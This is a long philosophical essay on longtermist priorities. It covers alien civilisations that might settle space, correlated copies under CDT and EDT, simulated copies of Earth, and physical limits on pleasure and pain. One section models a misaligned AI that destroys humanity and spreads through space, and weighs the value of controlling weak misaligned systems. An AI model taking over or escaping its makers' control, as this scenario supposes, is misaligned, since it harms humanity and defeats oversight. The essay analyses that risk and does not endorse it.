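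The small model in the previous section shows why CDT and EDT disagree so much. Suppose there is a 90% chance that an average of 0.001 other civilisations arise in a region that one civilisation could fill, and a 10% chance that the average is 10. In the first case, the space we leave almost certainly stays empty, while in the second, another civilisation almost certainly takes it.

A CDT agent multiplies each world's probability by the share of the region we would get, which is nearly all of it in the first world and a tenth in the second. The weights are 0.9 and 0.01, so others would use about 1% of what we leave. An agent who has the same beliefs about astronomy but counts exact copies also multiplies by the density of civilisations. The weights become 0.0009 and 0.1, so others would use about 99% of what we leave.

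Riché concludes that a CDT agent can mostly ignore the Civ-Saturation Hypothesis. That is true only if the agent rejects SIA, since a CDT agent who accepts SIA ends up with the same weights as an EDT agent. The figure also assumes total utilitarianism. An average utilitarian, who gives most of the weight to the possibility that we are alone, should expect others to use very little of the space we leave empty.

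If we count shapers, the neighbours who might take our space could also be correlated with us. Suppose two civilisations could each fill a region alone, and each has an independent 90% chance of surviving. The region stays empty with probability 1%. If one of them takes less care and its chance drops to 80%, that probability rises to 2%, but if both do, it rises to 4%. Neglect by both therefore adds three percentage points, compared with one point for neglect by one, but saves only twice the effort. Exact copies don't have this problem, since they are too far apart to settle the same galaxies.

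### What survival is then worth

Let *s* be the share of our space that others would settle, and *v* the value they would create with it as a fraction of what we would create. If humanity survives and expands, it adds 1 unit of value but displaces *s* × *v*. Preventing extinction is therefore worth

1 − *sv*

of its naive value, meaning its value if the space would otherwise stay empty. The middle column uses Riché's main estimate, and the last uses his ceiling for CDT under Cook's model, so its entries are minimums.

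| Value of others' use (*v*) | *s* = 0.64 | *s* = 0.84 | *s* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 68% | 58% | 75% |
| 1 | 36% | 16% | 50% |

The density of other civilisations and the value they would create matter equally, because only their product affects the result. If they would create nothing of value, their density makes no difference. Riché guesses that *v* is between 0.95 and 0.99, but uses 0.9 to be cautious. This leaves 24% of the naive value of survival, which he rounds to 25%. He also gives an 80% range for *v* of 0.25 to 2. At 0.25, survival keeps 79% of its naive value. At 2, its value is −68% of the naive figure, because humanity would be taking space from civilisations that would use it better. Survival becomes harmful on this measure once *v* passes 1.19. Someone who maximises expected value needs only the average of *v*, but with such a wide range,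 an estimated average near 1 could easily change.

Others might arrive up to 40 billion years later than we would, when many stars will have burned out, and this lowers *s*. Riché guesses that the delay loses only about 6% of the resources, since there may be other sources of energy, which reduces the estimate from 84% to 79%. A new technological species might also evolve on Earth, which will stay habitable for another one to two billion years, and this possibility raises *s*. If the chance of that is one half, and the species would use space as we would, our survival is worth only half its naive value even in an otherwise empty universe. With Riché's 84%, it would be worth 8% of its naive value.

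Philosophers disagree about that chance. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), an online discussion, William MacAskill puts it between 50% and 90% if an engineered pandemic kills us. Andreas Mogensen finds it plausible that the kind of culture that accumulates technology is a rare accident of evolution which no other lineage would repeat.

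None of this reduces the harm of extinction to people alive now. MacAskill notes that the US government values a statistical life at around $10 million, which implies that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that killed them all. Tremlett doubts that a number designed for much smaller trade-offs applies at that scale. Even so, people have strong reasons to prevent extinction, regardless of who settles other galaxies.

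### Extinction, alignment and an AI that spreads

Riché's first practical conclusion is that longtermists, who give great weight to effects on the far future, should care much less about nuclear and biological risks. He estimates that the funder Open Philanthropy spent 4.0% of its 2024 grants on biosecurity and pandemics and 18.4% on risks from advanced AI, so cutting the importance of biosecurity and pandemics by 75% would be a real change.

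The other conclusions concern AI. Riché assumes that a very capable AI will determine what humanity's expanding civilisation does. He calls the civilisation "aligned" if this AI effectively pursues good values and "misaligned" otherwise. In his model, aligned expansion is worth 1 and misaligned expansion 0. If humanity never expands, others produce 75% of what our expanding civilisation would have produced on average.

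In his optimistic scenario, humanity has an even chance of solving alignment. If it succeeds, it is certain to expand. If it fails, there is a 50% chance that a misaligned AI expands and a 50% chance that nobody does. An expanding civilisation from Earth therefore has a two-thirds chance of being aligned, and the space we leave is worth 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.5 to the universe. The table shows the gain from each change, per unit of probability moved.

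| Change | Nobody else uses the space | Others produce 75% as much |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion instead of none, with the same odds of alignment | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| No expansion instead of misaligned expansion | 0 | 0.50 |
| Aligned instead of misaligned expansion | 1 | 1 |

The middle row contains the least familiar result. Once a misaligned AI has destroyed humanity, its spread to the stars matters only if it takes space from other civilisations that might have done something good with it. In that case, stopping such an AI from spreading is three times as valuable as making expansion more likely in general. Riché suggests giving early AI systems a preference against colonising space, which their makers could remove later if the systems turned out to accept correction.

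Some safety work could therefore lose value. Methods of controlling weak misaligned systems may prevent exactly the disasters in which an AI destroys humanity but cannot survive alone or spread. Riché says such work could even do harm overall, though he thinks this unlikely. He also lists benefits that don't depend on preventing extinction, such as gaining time for alignment research and using early misaligned systems to do it.

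The ranking also changes less than it first appears, because alignment comes first in both columns. It still does when Riché assumes that probabilities near 0 or 1 are harder to move. In his pessimistic scenario, where humanity has a 1% chance of solving alignment, stopping a misaligned AI from spreading is worth only 0.015. Riché models other civilisations as similar to ours, so if we are likely to fail, they are too, and the AI would displace little good.

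### Would others use it as well?

Riché starts from a principle of mediocrity, which says that without information that sets humanity apart, we should expect it to do about as well as the average civilisation that expands. He thinks we know too little about the far future to move far from that expectation. He also argues that only certain kinds of civilisation get far enough to expand, because they must first come through a series of contests between forms of life, then species, then societies, and finally the people competing to influence the first very powerful AI. Evolution may favour cooperation in many of these contests, since reciprocity and reputation would help other social species as they helped ours.

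This is a reason to expect less variety among aliens than one might imagine, but similar origins don't guarantee similar results. The remarks Riché collects give reasons on both sides. Brian Tomasik thinks humans are probably more compassionate than a random replacement, though we might also create more of what we would count as suffering. Anthony DiGiovanni weighs humanity's widening moral concern against factory farming and genocide, and doubts that any argument from a sample of one can be robust.

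At Tremlett's symposium, Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker, called the similarity hypothesis implausible because we can steer humanity's future but not any other civilisation's. Riché answered that the hypothesis concerns expected value, not control. John then asked whether we might as well release a misaligned AI, since that seems much like letting other civilisations take over. Riché replied that other civilisations, like ours, have some chance of aligning their AI, whereas with a misaligned AI the attempt at alignment has already failed. This answers John's question about AI but leaves his objection about steering unanswered.

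MacAskill made the same point in another way. He supposed that our civilisation's value is *V*, but could become much higher or lower if we all worked on it, and asked which of these values we should assign to the other civilisations. Riché said the choice hardly matters while our efforts change *V* by less than about 1%, but could matter a great deal for someone choosing the values of the first superintelligent AI.

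This seems right for one person's small contribution, but not for humanity's efforts as a whole. If we raised our chance of alignment from 50% to 100% while other civilisations stayed at 50%, *v* would fall to 0.5, and survival would be worth 58% of its naive value instead of 16%. Our survival therefore matters more the better we expect to make our future. An EDT agent might reply that our success would be evidence that other civilisations succeed too, which would keep *v* closer to 1. That reply requires correlations with civilisations unlike ours, not just with exact copies.

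Consciousness could be a bigger difference between us and the others. An astrobiologist commenting on Riché's first post suggested that aliens might behave much as we do but feel nothing. Riché replied that if consciousness has no effect on behaviour, we have no reason to think our artificial descendants are more likely than theirs to have it. If it does affect behaviour, evolution probably selected for it elsewhere too. The commenter still wanted near certainty before risking a universe without feeling. For someone who maximises expected value, a 20% chance that the others feel nothing only lowers *v* from 1 to 0.8, and survival is then worth 33% of its naive value. Someone more averse to the worst outcome would give survival more weight.

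### Does impartiality require it?

One could accept everything above and still prefer human settlement because the settlers would be human. Riché addresses his argument to impartial people. If there are moral facts, he takes impartiality to mean pursuing the best values, whoever holds them. If there are none, he takes it to mean treating species symmetrically, so that someone who values a thing only because humans value it should also value things because aliens value them.

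The second requirement is stronger than ordinary impartiality. A utilitarian counts an alien's pleasure equally with a human's, but need not count a galaxy of sorted pebbles as valuable just because aliens prize it. For a utilitarian, *v* depends on how much welfare aliens would create, which is an empirical matter that impartiality alone does not determine.

Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz argue that what we would value on reflection probably depends partly on human culture and the human brain, so we should prefer that our own descendants settle space. If so, *v* could be far below 1. But those descendants will have billions of years to change, and might share little with us. The argument for preferring them is strongest if something fixes their values early.

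### How much weight the numbers can bear

The astrobiologist also thought we understand the origin of life too poorly for it to guide large donations, since producing a number doesn't by itself make anyone more certain. Another commenter replied that distrusting a best guess about aliens doesn't justify setting their contribution to zero. On that view, someone who is truly clueless about aliens can't say whether preventing extinction raises or lowers the total welfare of sentient beings.

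Riché answered that more uncertainty strengthens his case, because a wider prior includes more crowded worlds, which contain far more of our copies. This works as long as the prior gives non-negligible probability to densities both above and below about one expanding civilisation per reachable region. In the small model, a 10% chance of a crowded world was enough to produce a figure of 99%. The estimate is therefore fairly insensitive to errors in the width of the prior, but it depends almost entirely on counting copies. Anyone who found the presumptuous philosopher's confidence absurd has the same reason to distrust the 84%.

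Even someone who accepts the estimate may not need to change their priorities. MacAskill said at the symposium that it could lower the value of preventing extinction by one order of magnitude at most. Riché agreed, unless a successor would soon evolve on Earth or intelligent life turned out to be much more common than he assumes. At 16%, the reduction is about sixfold. That could change the result of a close comparison, but not one in which preventing extinction had looked a hundred times more valuable.

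Another argument for similar priorities doesn't involve aliens. In *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) reject the principle that we should above all maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. They expect AI-enforced institutions and early settlement of space to fix values and the distribution of power this century, so decisions could have permanent effects without leading to anything close to catastrophe. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* likewise argues that many other interventions rival existential risk reduction in expected value. On this argument, improving the future may be the better use of the next dollar even if survival keeps its full naive value.

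## How many of our copies are simulated

The case for improving the long-term future assumes that our civilisation will last. Cook's model excludes copies of us in short-lived computer simulations because they control so little. But if advanced civilisations run many simulations of planets like ours, most of our copies may live in them. If the owners of a simulated Earth switch it off in 2100, work on the far future achieves nothing there, but relieving someone's pain today does as much good as it would elsewhere. The shared parameter here is the fraction of all advanced computation that goes into simulating planets at our stage of history, shortly before a civilisation spreads into space.

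### Bostrom's simulation argument

In 2003, Bostrom argued that a computer with the mass of a planet could simulate the entire mental history of humanity in one second, using less than a millionth of its power. An advanced civilisation might build many such computers. If enough civilisations used them this way, simulated people with lives like ours would vastly outnumber everyone else. Bostrom concluded that at least one of three claims is true: almost no civilisations reach that level of technology, almost no civilisations that reach it run many simulations of people like us, or we are almost certainly simulated ourselves. He doesn't say which, but Thomas (2024) writes in *Simulation Expectation* that Bostrom seems to give about a one-third probability to simulated people being the large majority.

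### Helping now or shaping the future

Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, applies this to altruism. He defines far-future fanaticism as the view that the far future matters so much that the direct effects of our actions on beings alive today are negligible. His example of helping now is replacing lawns with gravel so that fewer insects live and suffer there. His example of far-future work is persuading people that running detailed simulations of ecosystems is wrong because of the suffering they would contain. To keep the comparison simple, he ignores the effect each act would also have on the other period.

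The comparison depends on five quantities. Tomasik measures sentience in years of typical human experience, with simpler minds counting for less.

| Symbol | Meaning | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | Sentience in all the computations an average civilisation will run | *E*/*N* is perhaps below 10^−30 |
| *E* | Sentience on a planet like Earth over the next century or two | (as above) |
| *T* | How much more it matters to influence a unit of sentience in the far future than one today | 10^4 |
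| *D* | How effective we are at helping the far future, relative to helping now | 10^−3 |
| *F* | Fraction of *N* that goes into simulating whole planets at our stage | 10^−6 |

The civilisation that grows from a real planet at our stage produces *N* units of sentience and uses a fraction *F* of them for simulated planets like its own. Each simulated planet contains about *E* units, so there are *NF*/*E* simulated planets for every real one. This assumes that civilisations simulate each kind of planet in proportion to how common it is.

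Now suppose that all our copies help the beings around them. Each copy's work is worth an amount proportional to *E*, so the total for one real planet and its simulated counterparts is *E* × (1 + *NF*/*E*), or *E* + *NF*. If all the copies work on the far future instead, only those on the real planet have one to influence, and the total is *N* × *T* × *D*. Dividing the second total by the first gives the value of far-future work relative to helping now:

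*NTD*/(*E* + *NF*) = *TD*/(*E*/*N* + *F*).

With Tomasik's estimates, *E*/*N* is too small to matter, and the ratio is 10^4 × 10^−3/10^−6 = 10^7. Far-future work is still ten million times as valuable as helping now, but without simulations it would be 10^31 times as valuable.

A bigger future changes this result surprisingly little. The table shows the ratio for futures of different sizes, with *T* × *D* fixed at 10.

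| Future sentience relative to the present (*N*/*E*) | No simulations | *F* = 10^−6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^3 | 10^4 | about 10^4 |
| 10^6 | 10^7 | 5 × 10^6 |
| 10^9 | 10^10 | about 10^7 |
| 10^30 | 10^31 | 10^7 |

If *N* becomes ten times as large, there is ten times as much future to influence. But civilisations also run ten times as many simulations of our period, so any help we give today is repeated in ten times as many places. Once *F* is well above *E*/*N*, these effects cancel, and the ratio stays close to *TD*/*F* however large the future is.

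### Where the estimates come from

Tomasik bases *D* on two differences between the near and the far future. The first is that it is harder to know whether an act will help in the far future. He might be 75% confident that an act will reduce the number of wild animals in the near term, with a 25% chance that it will increase it, a net advantage of 50 percentage points. On many questions about the far future he would be only 53% confident, a net advantage of 6 points, about a tenth as much. The second is that later generations may reverse what we achieve, and the AI systems that follow them may not keep our values, so he multiplies by a further 1/100. Preventing extinction is less vulnerable to such reversals. Without that factor of 1/100, *D* would be 0.1 and the ratio would be 10^9.

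The estimate for *T* assumes that 0.01% of future sentience consists of experiences 100 million times as intense as ordinary ones on Earth. These alone raise the average intensity to 10^4 times that of ordinary experiences, but whether they are possible is also unknown.

For *F*, Tomasik imagines a 0.05% chance that civilisations devote 20% of their sentience to simulating the past, which averages out to one part in 10,000. He guesses that 1% of these simulations cover our stage, since others may cover the origin of life, prehistory or the years after superintelligent AI arrives. He admits that civilisations might devote nearly all their sentience to such simulations, or less than one part in 10^15.

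Tomasik rightly warns against treating 10^7 as settled, because other reasonable inputs could favour helping now. A larger *F* alone could not, because simulations of our period can't take up more than all of a civilisation's computation, which limits *F* to 1. With *T* × *D* at 10, far-future work would still be ten times as valuable as helping now even if civilisations simulated nothing but our century. Helping now wins only if *T* × *D* is below *F*. For example, if future experiences were no more intense than ours and no easier to influence, *T* would be 1 and *T* × *D* would be 0.001, so helping now would win if *F* were above 0.001. The case for helping now therefore depends as much on how poorly we can steer the far future as on how many simulations there are.

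### Why a single copy gets the same ratio

A CDT agent that uses SSA arrives at the same formula, even though it doesn't count what its copies do. Suppose its reference class is all the people who believe they live on Earth before the settlement of space. For every real planet there are *NF*/*E* simulated ones, so the chance of being on a real planet is *E*/(*E* + *NF*). Far-future work is worth *NTD* on a real planet and nothing on a simulated one, while helping now is worth *E* on both. The ratio of their expected values is again *NTD*/(*E* + *NF*).

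Choosing for all copies multiplies the value of helping now by the number of copies. SSA instead divides the value of far-future work by that number, which changes the ratio between the two values by the same amount. Robin Hanson had earlier suggested, similarly, that people who might be in a short simulation should care less about the future and live more for today. Saad (2023), in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, argues that the risk of someone shutting down our universe weakens the case for longtermist work, whether or not we can reduce that risk.

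### When *F* is uncertain

Whether the two methods agree depends on knowing *F*. Let *T* × *D* be 10 and *E*/*N* be 10^−30. If *F* is certainly 0, far-future work is 10^31 times as valuable as helping now. Suppose instead that *F* has a 1% chance of being 0.01. The table shows what all the copies achieve per real planet, in units of *E*.

| | *F* is 0 (99%) | *F* is 0.01 (1%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
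| **Far-future work** | 10^31 | 10^31 | 10^31 |
| **Helping now** | 1 | 10^28 | 10^26 |

A 1% chance of many simulations lowers the ratio of the expected values from 10^31 to 10^5, because almost all the expected value of helping now comes from that chance.

Averaging the ratios instead would be misleading, because a ratio doesn't show how much is at stake. The ratio is 10^31 if *F* is 0 and 10^3 if *F* is 0.01, so the average is still about 10^31, which makes the simulations seem irrelevant. To see the problem, suppose one ticket always pays £100, and another is equally likely to pay £1 or £10,000. The first pays either 100 times as much as the second or a hundredth as much, so on average it pays about 50 times as much. By the same method, the second also pays about 50 times as much as the first. The second ticket is better, because its expected payment is about £5,000 and the first's is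 £100.

One can simplify the calculation for all copies by putting the mean of *F* into the formula, because the value of helping now rises in proportion to *F* while the value of far-future work stays the same. Here the mean is 10^−4, so the formula gives 10/10^−4 = 10^5.

A CDT agent who uses SSA gets a very different result. Helping now is worth *E* to this agent whatever *F* is, so it is correct to average the ratios. The agent has a 99% chance of living in a universe without simulations, where far-future work is 10^31 times as valuable, and the small chance of being one simulated person among many hardly affects the result. If it used SIA instead, it would get 10^5, because CDT with SIA again gives the same answer as counting all the copies.

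This explains why a common defence of far-future work succeeds for some people and fails for others. The defence is that we might not be simulated, and our influence would then be astronomically larger than anything we could achieve by helping now. Tomasik quotes a comparison credited to Michael Vassar, that someone who thinks they are Napoleon should act like Napoleon even if nearly everyone who thinks so is in a mental institution, because the real Napoleon's actions matter so much. Tomasik replies that the defence considers only one copy. The patients correspond to simulated copies, of which there may be 10^28, and if they all choose as Napoleon does, what they achieve together also counts.

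An average utilitarian who counts all copies also gets 10^5, although average and total utilitarians disagreed sharply about crowded universes. *F* determines how a civilisation divides its computation, but if *N* is fixed, it doesn't change the total amount of sentience. The same improvement therefore changes the average by about the same amount whatever *F* is.

### Would anyone simulate our century so often?

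If simulators were equally interested in every part of history, our period's share of simulated sentience would be no larger than its share of real sentience. *F* would then be at most about *E*/*N*, and the ratio would be at least 5 × 10^30. An *F* of 10^−6 implies that simulators run 10^24 copies of our period for each real one, so they must find it vastly more interesting than most of the future.

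Similarly, if simulations run for billions of years, nearly all their sentience comes after our era. Tomasik imagines a civilisation that runs two simulations, each a fifth as large as itself, in which only 10^−20 of the sentience comes before the settlement of space. *F* is then no more than about 10^−20, and the ratio is at least 10^21. Our copies in those simulations would also have futures to influence, but a civilisation can't simulate more sentience than it can compute, so counting those futures could at most roughly double the value of far-future work.

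Tomasik gives several reasons to expect short simulations. Simulators can run many of them with the computing power needed for a single long one. Simulations may also resemble computer processes and companies, which tend to end quickly, with only a few lasting long. A simulation of real history would become less accurate the longer it ran, and the years just before a civilisation expands may be the most useful to study because they shape what follows. Even a long simulation might contain civilisations that run short simulations of their own.

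None of this shows that the figure is as high as 10^−6. But because the calculation uses the mean of *F*, a sceptic has to be very confident that *F* is tiny to restore the original result. For the mean to be 10^−20, for example, the chance that *F* is 0.01 can be at most one in 10^18. Tomasik guesses that *F* itself is unlikely to be below 10^−15 or 10^−20, since a few civilisations might value simulations of history for their own sake.

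This reply relies on a small chance that an enormous number of copies exist, just as the people it answers rely on a small chance of influencing an enormous future. Anyone who accepts this kind of reasoning about the far future has no obvious reason to reject it for simulations, and anyone who distrusts it should do so in both cases.

### What simulated copies can achieve

If simulated people feel nothing, helping them is worthless. Saad thinks that if technological progress continues for the next century, there is about a 60% chance that large simulations with conscious minds will become feasible. If they do, he thinks there is about a 25% chance that nobody will run them on a large scale. Given continued progress, the chance that they become feasible and somebody runs them on a large scale is therefore about 45%.

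However, doubts about digital consciousness also apply to the far future, where most minds would probably be digital. If there is a 60% chance that such minds are conscious, the expected values of helping now and of far-future work both fall by about 40%, so their ratio hardly changes. The objection is stronger if we expect biological people to fill the future, but even then it raises the value of far-future work relative to helping now by less than a factor of two.

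Others doubt that it matters whether the same experience happens once or a billion times. If it doesn't, helping a billion identical people is worth little more than helping one, so our many copies add little to the value of helping now. The value of helping the far future would fall less, since the far future might contain a greater variety of minds. Tomasik answers with Bostrom's argument that in an infinite universe, every possible human experience probably occurs somewhere whatever we do, so if repetitions didn't count, we could never prevent any pain. Most total utilitarians would accept this answer, since they already count each sufferer separately.

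Some simulations might include only one person, or a few people, with a full mental life. Hanson describes a simulated party that lasts a single night. If a guest wanders out into the city, the program deletes the people at the party and creates new ones in the street. Simulating one person takes far less computation than simulating the world's population, so we might have many more copies in simulations of this kind. Those copies have no distant strangers to help and no far future.

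Such simulations therefore leave Tomasik's ratio unchanged, but they favour helping oneself and the people nearby over both alternatives. Tomasik thinks the effect is small. A civilisation that repeatedly simulates one particular person is probably much rarer than one that simulates many different people, and it is hard to fake a person's friends convincingly without simulating them as well. Those friends would need convincing friends too, so it may be easiest to simulate everyone. Animals are easier to leave out. If 20 of our copies lived in worlds without animals for each one in a world with them, an attempt to help animals would work for only one copy in 21.

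If we are in a simulation, reducing the number of wild animals could also lead to more simulations, because each would need less computing power and the owner might use the freed power to run more of them. Suppose each simulation contains 10,000 years of animal experience for every year of human experience, and all our copies reduce the animals by 90%. If the owner keeps the total amount of simulated sentience the same, the number of simulations rises almost tenfold, and total animal experience falls by less than 0.1%. Tomasik replies that much of the computing power may go into processes such as weather, which would limit how much is freed, and that a scientist may need only a certain number of runs. Still, the example shows that multiplying an act's effect by the number of copies can be misleading if the copies share a limited resource.

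### Is the simulation argument sound?

Tomasik's calculation requires estimates of what advanced civilisations can compute, though it doesn't require that we are probably simulated. Our evidence for those estimates comes from the world we see, and if we are in a simulation, the world outside may be quite different.

Thomas raises a problem for the usual version of Bostrom's argument, which needs evidence that simulated people greatly outnumber unsimulated ones. Suppose we discovered that people in our world were running simulations with far more inhabitants than our world has. This would be straightforward evidence of that only if we assumed that our world was not simulated, but the argument is supposed to make that assumption unlikely.

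Thomas's alternative starts by supposing that we are not simulated, so that we can take our evidence about computers at face value. In his example, that evidence then gives a 90% chance that no simulated people exist and a 10% chance that there are 100 for every unsimulated person. The expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is therefore 10. Thomas proves that the odds that we are simulated must be at least as high as this ratio.

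We can see why by giving a weight of 1 to being unsimulated in a universe with simulations. Being unsimulated in a universe without them is nine times as likely, so it gets 9. In the universe with simulations, we are 100 times as likely to be simulated as not, so being simulated gets 100. The odds that we are simulated are therefore 100 to 10, even though simulations seemed unlikely at first.

The proof is sound, but someone who accepts SSA can reject the 10% figure. Suppose an outsider would give the universe with simulations a 10% probability. Only one person in 101 in that universe is unsimulated, so under SSA, learning that one was unsimulated would reduce the probability from 10% to about 0.1%. The expected ratio would then be only 0.11, and the overall chance of being simulated would be just under 10%. Under SIA, the probability is still 10% after one learns that one is unsimulated,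 as Thomas's example requires. ADT again avoids the dispute.

Thomas also has to decide which people to compare us with. He chooses people on slight variants of twenty-first-century Earth. But our universe seems to be more than ten billion years old and mostly lifeless, and few simulators would bother to create all that empty space. If the comparison includes only people whose universe really is this old and empty, few of them are simulated. But leaving out the universe's age and emptiness would mean ignoring evidence that we are not simulated. Thomas tentatively suggests that our evidence may be only that the universe looks old and empty, which would be equally true in a good simulation.

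Even finding a laboratory full of simulated worlds would not clearly show that we were simulated ourselves. Suppose an unsimulated world runs 100 simulations, and each of those runs 100 more. About 99% of all these worlds contain no simulations, so finding some would be evidence that we were near the top. The chance that we were in the unsimulated world would rise from one in 10,101 to one in 101.

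In *A Stranger Priority?*, Carlsmith (2022) prefers a version of the simulation argument that doesn't rely on facts about computing power. One problem with starting from our ordinary picture of the world is that it already includes our location. Suppose our descendants will run nine simulations of this century, none with the crack in your kitchen window. You can see the crack, so that picture implies you are in none of them. It is better to ask what would have been reasonable to believe before you looked. A cracked window is no more likely to appear in an original world than in any one of its simulations. If you treat all ten places as equally likely, the chance that you are in the original is 10%.

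If this reasoning extends to worlds with different numbers of people, it becomes the presumptuous philosopher's reasoning, which Carlsmith thinks we should consider accepting. Even if all our evidence suggested that nobody could ever build a simulation, it might be better to bet that we live in a universe whose inhabitants run countless simulations of people with exactly that evidence.

The choice between helping now and working on the far future also depends on whether we have copies both inside and outside simulations. If the simulators' physics differs from ours, there may be no unsimulated copy of us, in which case our work on the far future would achieve nothing. If human brains depend on processes that take too much computation to simulate, there may be no simulated copies, and helping now would happen only once per real planet. A 99% chance that we have no unsimulated copies would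 reduce Tomasik's ratio from 10^7 to 10^5, while a 99% chance that we have no simulated copies would raise it to 10^9.

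## How much suffering or happiness is possible

Tomasik estimates that work on the far future is ten million times as valuable as helping now, partly because he assumes that some future experiences will be far more intense than ours. If they could be no more intense than ours, his other figures would give a factor of only a thousand. How intensely a creature can feel depends partly on its species. But there may also be a limit to how much happiness or suffering any mind could get from a given amount of energy. Such a limit would depend only on physics and on what minds are, so it would be the same for every civilisation.

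### What could set the limit

How much suffering or happiness is possible depends partly on how much computers can compute. Tomasik's Reducing Suffering essay *Is there suffering in fundamental physics* discusses Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. This minimum is proportional to temperature, so a computer in deep space, at 3 degrees above absolute zero, could erase about a hundred times as many bits with the same energy as one at room temperature. Reversible computers, which are designed to avoid erasing information, might do even more with the same energy.

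But nobody knows how much computation an experience needs. If pleasure is proportional to a mind's hardware, doubling the hardware doubles the pleasure. If its intensity were just a number in memory, each extra bit would double the largest possible number, and a tiny device could register a pleasure more intense than any on Earth. In *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, Sandberg and Manheim (2021) think it unlikely that anything we value consists solely of storing huge numbers. That seems right, but we still don't know how intensity depends on a mind's structure.

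Human experience gives a little evidence about how widely the intensity of feelings can range. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, propose that our strongest pleasures and pains are at least a hundred times as intense as our mildest. They asked 97 adults to compare the most intense experience they could recall with the second most intense, and over half said the first was at least twice as intense. If all our experiences fell within a narrow range, the top two would usually be closer together. But this was a small pilot survey and relied on people putting numbers on remembered feelings.

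Even a perfect survey would describe only human brains, and it might miss the extremes. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), which collects expert forecasts, notes that we may have no clear idea of the outer limits of human happiness and suffering. The limits for minds we have never met or built are even harder to judge.

### Is achievable value finite?

Sandberg and Manheim argue that no civilisation can achieve infinite value. If the expansion of space keeps accelerating, a civilisation can reach only a finite amount of matter. Its time is also limited if, as they expect, protons decay and black holes evaporate, leaving isolated particles that cannot support minds.

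A finite region can also hold only a finite amount of information. Storing more takes more energy, and too much energy in one place forms a black hole. This limits storage to about 10^66 bits per cubic centimetre, and the energy within our reach would allow about 10^122 bits in total. Computing speed is also limited, to 6 × 10^33 operations per second for each joule. A region that holds *n* bits has 2^*n* possible states. If value depends only on the physical state of the world, there are finitely many outcomes to rank, and the best is a finite number of steps above the worst.

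Some people think certain goods are infinitely better than others, so no number of bananas could be worth as much as a human life. Sandberg and Manheim reply that finite numbers can represent such a preference in a finite world. Suppose a world can hold at most ten units of each of three goods, and one unit of a better good always outranks any amount of the worse ones. Values of 121, 11 and 1 preserve this ranking, because ten units of the second good and ten of the third add up to 120. Sandberg and Manheim's formula gives the first good a value of 101, which is too low, but correcting it doesn't affect their argument.

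Economic growth would quickly meet physical limits. If the world economy grew 2% a year, it would be 10^860 times its present size in 100,000 years, about the time it would take to settle the Milky Way at nearly the speed of light. The galaxy's ordinary matter would make about 10^67 carbon atoms, so each atom would have to be worth 10^793 of today's world economies.

The argument relies on current physics, which later discoveries could overturn. Sandberg and Manheim answer that relativity and quantum mechanics mostly added restrictions to what earlier theories allowed. They also assume that only the effects we cause matter to our decisions. An EDT agent with infinitely many copies could face an infinite total, even if each copy can achieve only a finite amount. For such an agent, the useful figure is the limit for each civilisation or each joule.

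Knowing that this limit is finite does little to help anyone choose, because the argument for a finite limit would be equally sound whether the best possible experience were ten times as good as our best or 10^100 times as good.

### Pleasure and pain per joule

The limit might also differ between pleasure and pain. Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, imagines computers designed to produce as much pleasure ("hedonium") or pain ("dolorium") as possible from each unit of energy. If a civilisation spent a substantial part of its resources on either, the result would far outweigh everything that humans and other animals feel. Shulman's default assumption is that hedonium produces as much pleasure per joule as dolorium produces pain.

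In animals, the worst pains may well be stronger than the best pleasures, because an animal loses far more potential offspring from a fatal injury than it gains from one mating. But these feelings evolved to control behaviour, and an engineer who wanted only to maximise the intensity of pleasure or pain would not have to copy the pattern. Shulman also thinks pleasure and pain make similar demands on memory, reflection and decision-making.

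The writer Gwern objected in a comment that far more physical states are deadly than healthy. Pleasure might therefore need a more orderly arrangement than pain, and more energy to maintain it. Shulman replied that evolution linked pain to damage in living bodies, and that artificial minds need not have that link.

Knutsson (2017) doubts that the question is clear enough to answer. He compares it to asking whether a joule could produce more units of fear or of pride, when nobody has defined a unit of either. He adds that equal totals would not imply equal intensity, since the same total could consist of a few extreme experiences or many mild ones. Machines for producing pain might also be easier to build, even if they took no less energy to run.

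Alternatively, pleasure may have a much lower ceiling than pain. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* mentions an Epicurean view on which pleasure reaches its limit when pain is completely absent. If that is correct, no state is as far above contentment as agony is below it.

An asymmetry between *H* and *D* could make the same policy good or bad everywhere. Suppose, for illustration, that every expanding civilisation would spend 1% of its energy on hedonium and 0.01% on dolorium. If *H* and *D* are equal, each civilisation creates a hundred times as much pleasure as pain. If *D* is a hundred times *H*, the two cancel, and if *D* is a thousand times *H*, there is ten times as much pain as pleasure. In that last case, an agent who helped its civilisation expand would have made things worse, and so would every copy of that agent.

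The amounts of hedonium and dolorium might also rise together. A commenter on Shulman's post suggested that groups who wanted to create hedonium would be vulnerable to rivals who threatened to create dolorium. The commenter also thought competition might favour civilisations that spent their resources on reproduction and produced little of either.

An agent's values can have the same effect as a physical asymmetry. Someone who gives a unit of pain a hundred times the weight of a unit of pleasure would see no net benefit in the example even if *H* and *D* were equal. Unlike *H* and *D*, however, this weight can vary from one civilisation to another.

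### Rare extremes

Tomasik gets an average intensity of 10^4 by supposing that 0.01% of future experience is 10^8 times as intense as ours. If the rest is about as intense as ours, that 0.01% accounts for 99.99% of the total. He chose figures closer to what he expects on average than to what he thinks most likely, because extreme possibilities can dominate an average.

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* quotes Dostoevsky's remark that one might give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss that came with his epilepsy. If "a few" means three, each of those seconds would be worth about 10^8 ordinary ones. Forethought doubts that he would really have made the trade.

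The same average could arise differently. Suppose there is a 0.01% chance that the laws of nature allow all future experience to be 10^8 times as intense as ours, and that otherwise they allow none of it to be. The expected intensity is still about 10^4 times ours. But here either every civilisation can have extreme experiences or none can, whereas in Tomasik's example an average civilisation has some.

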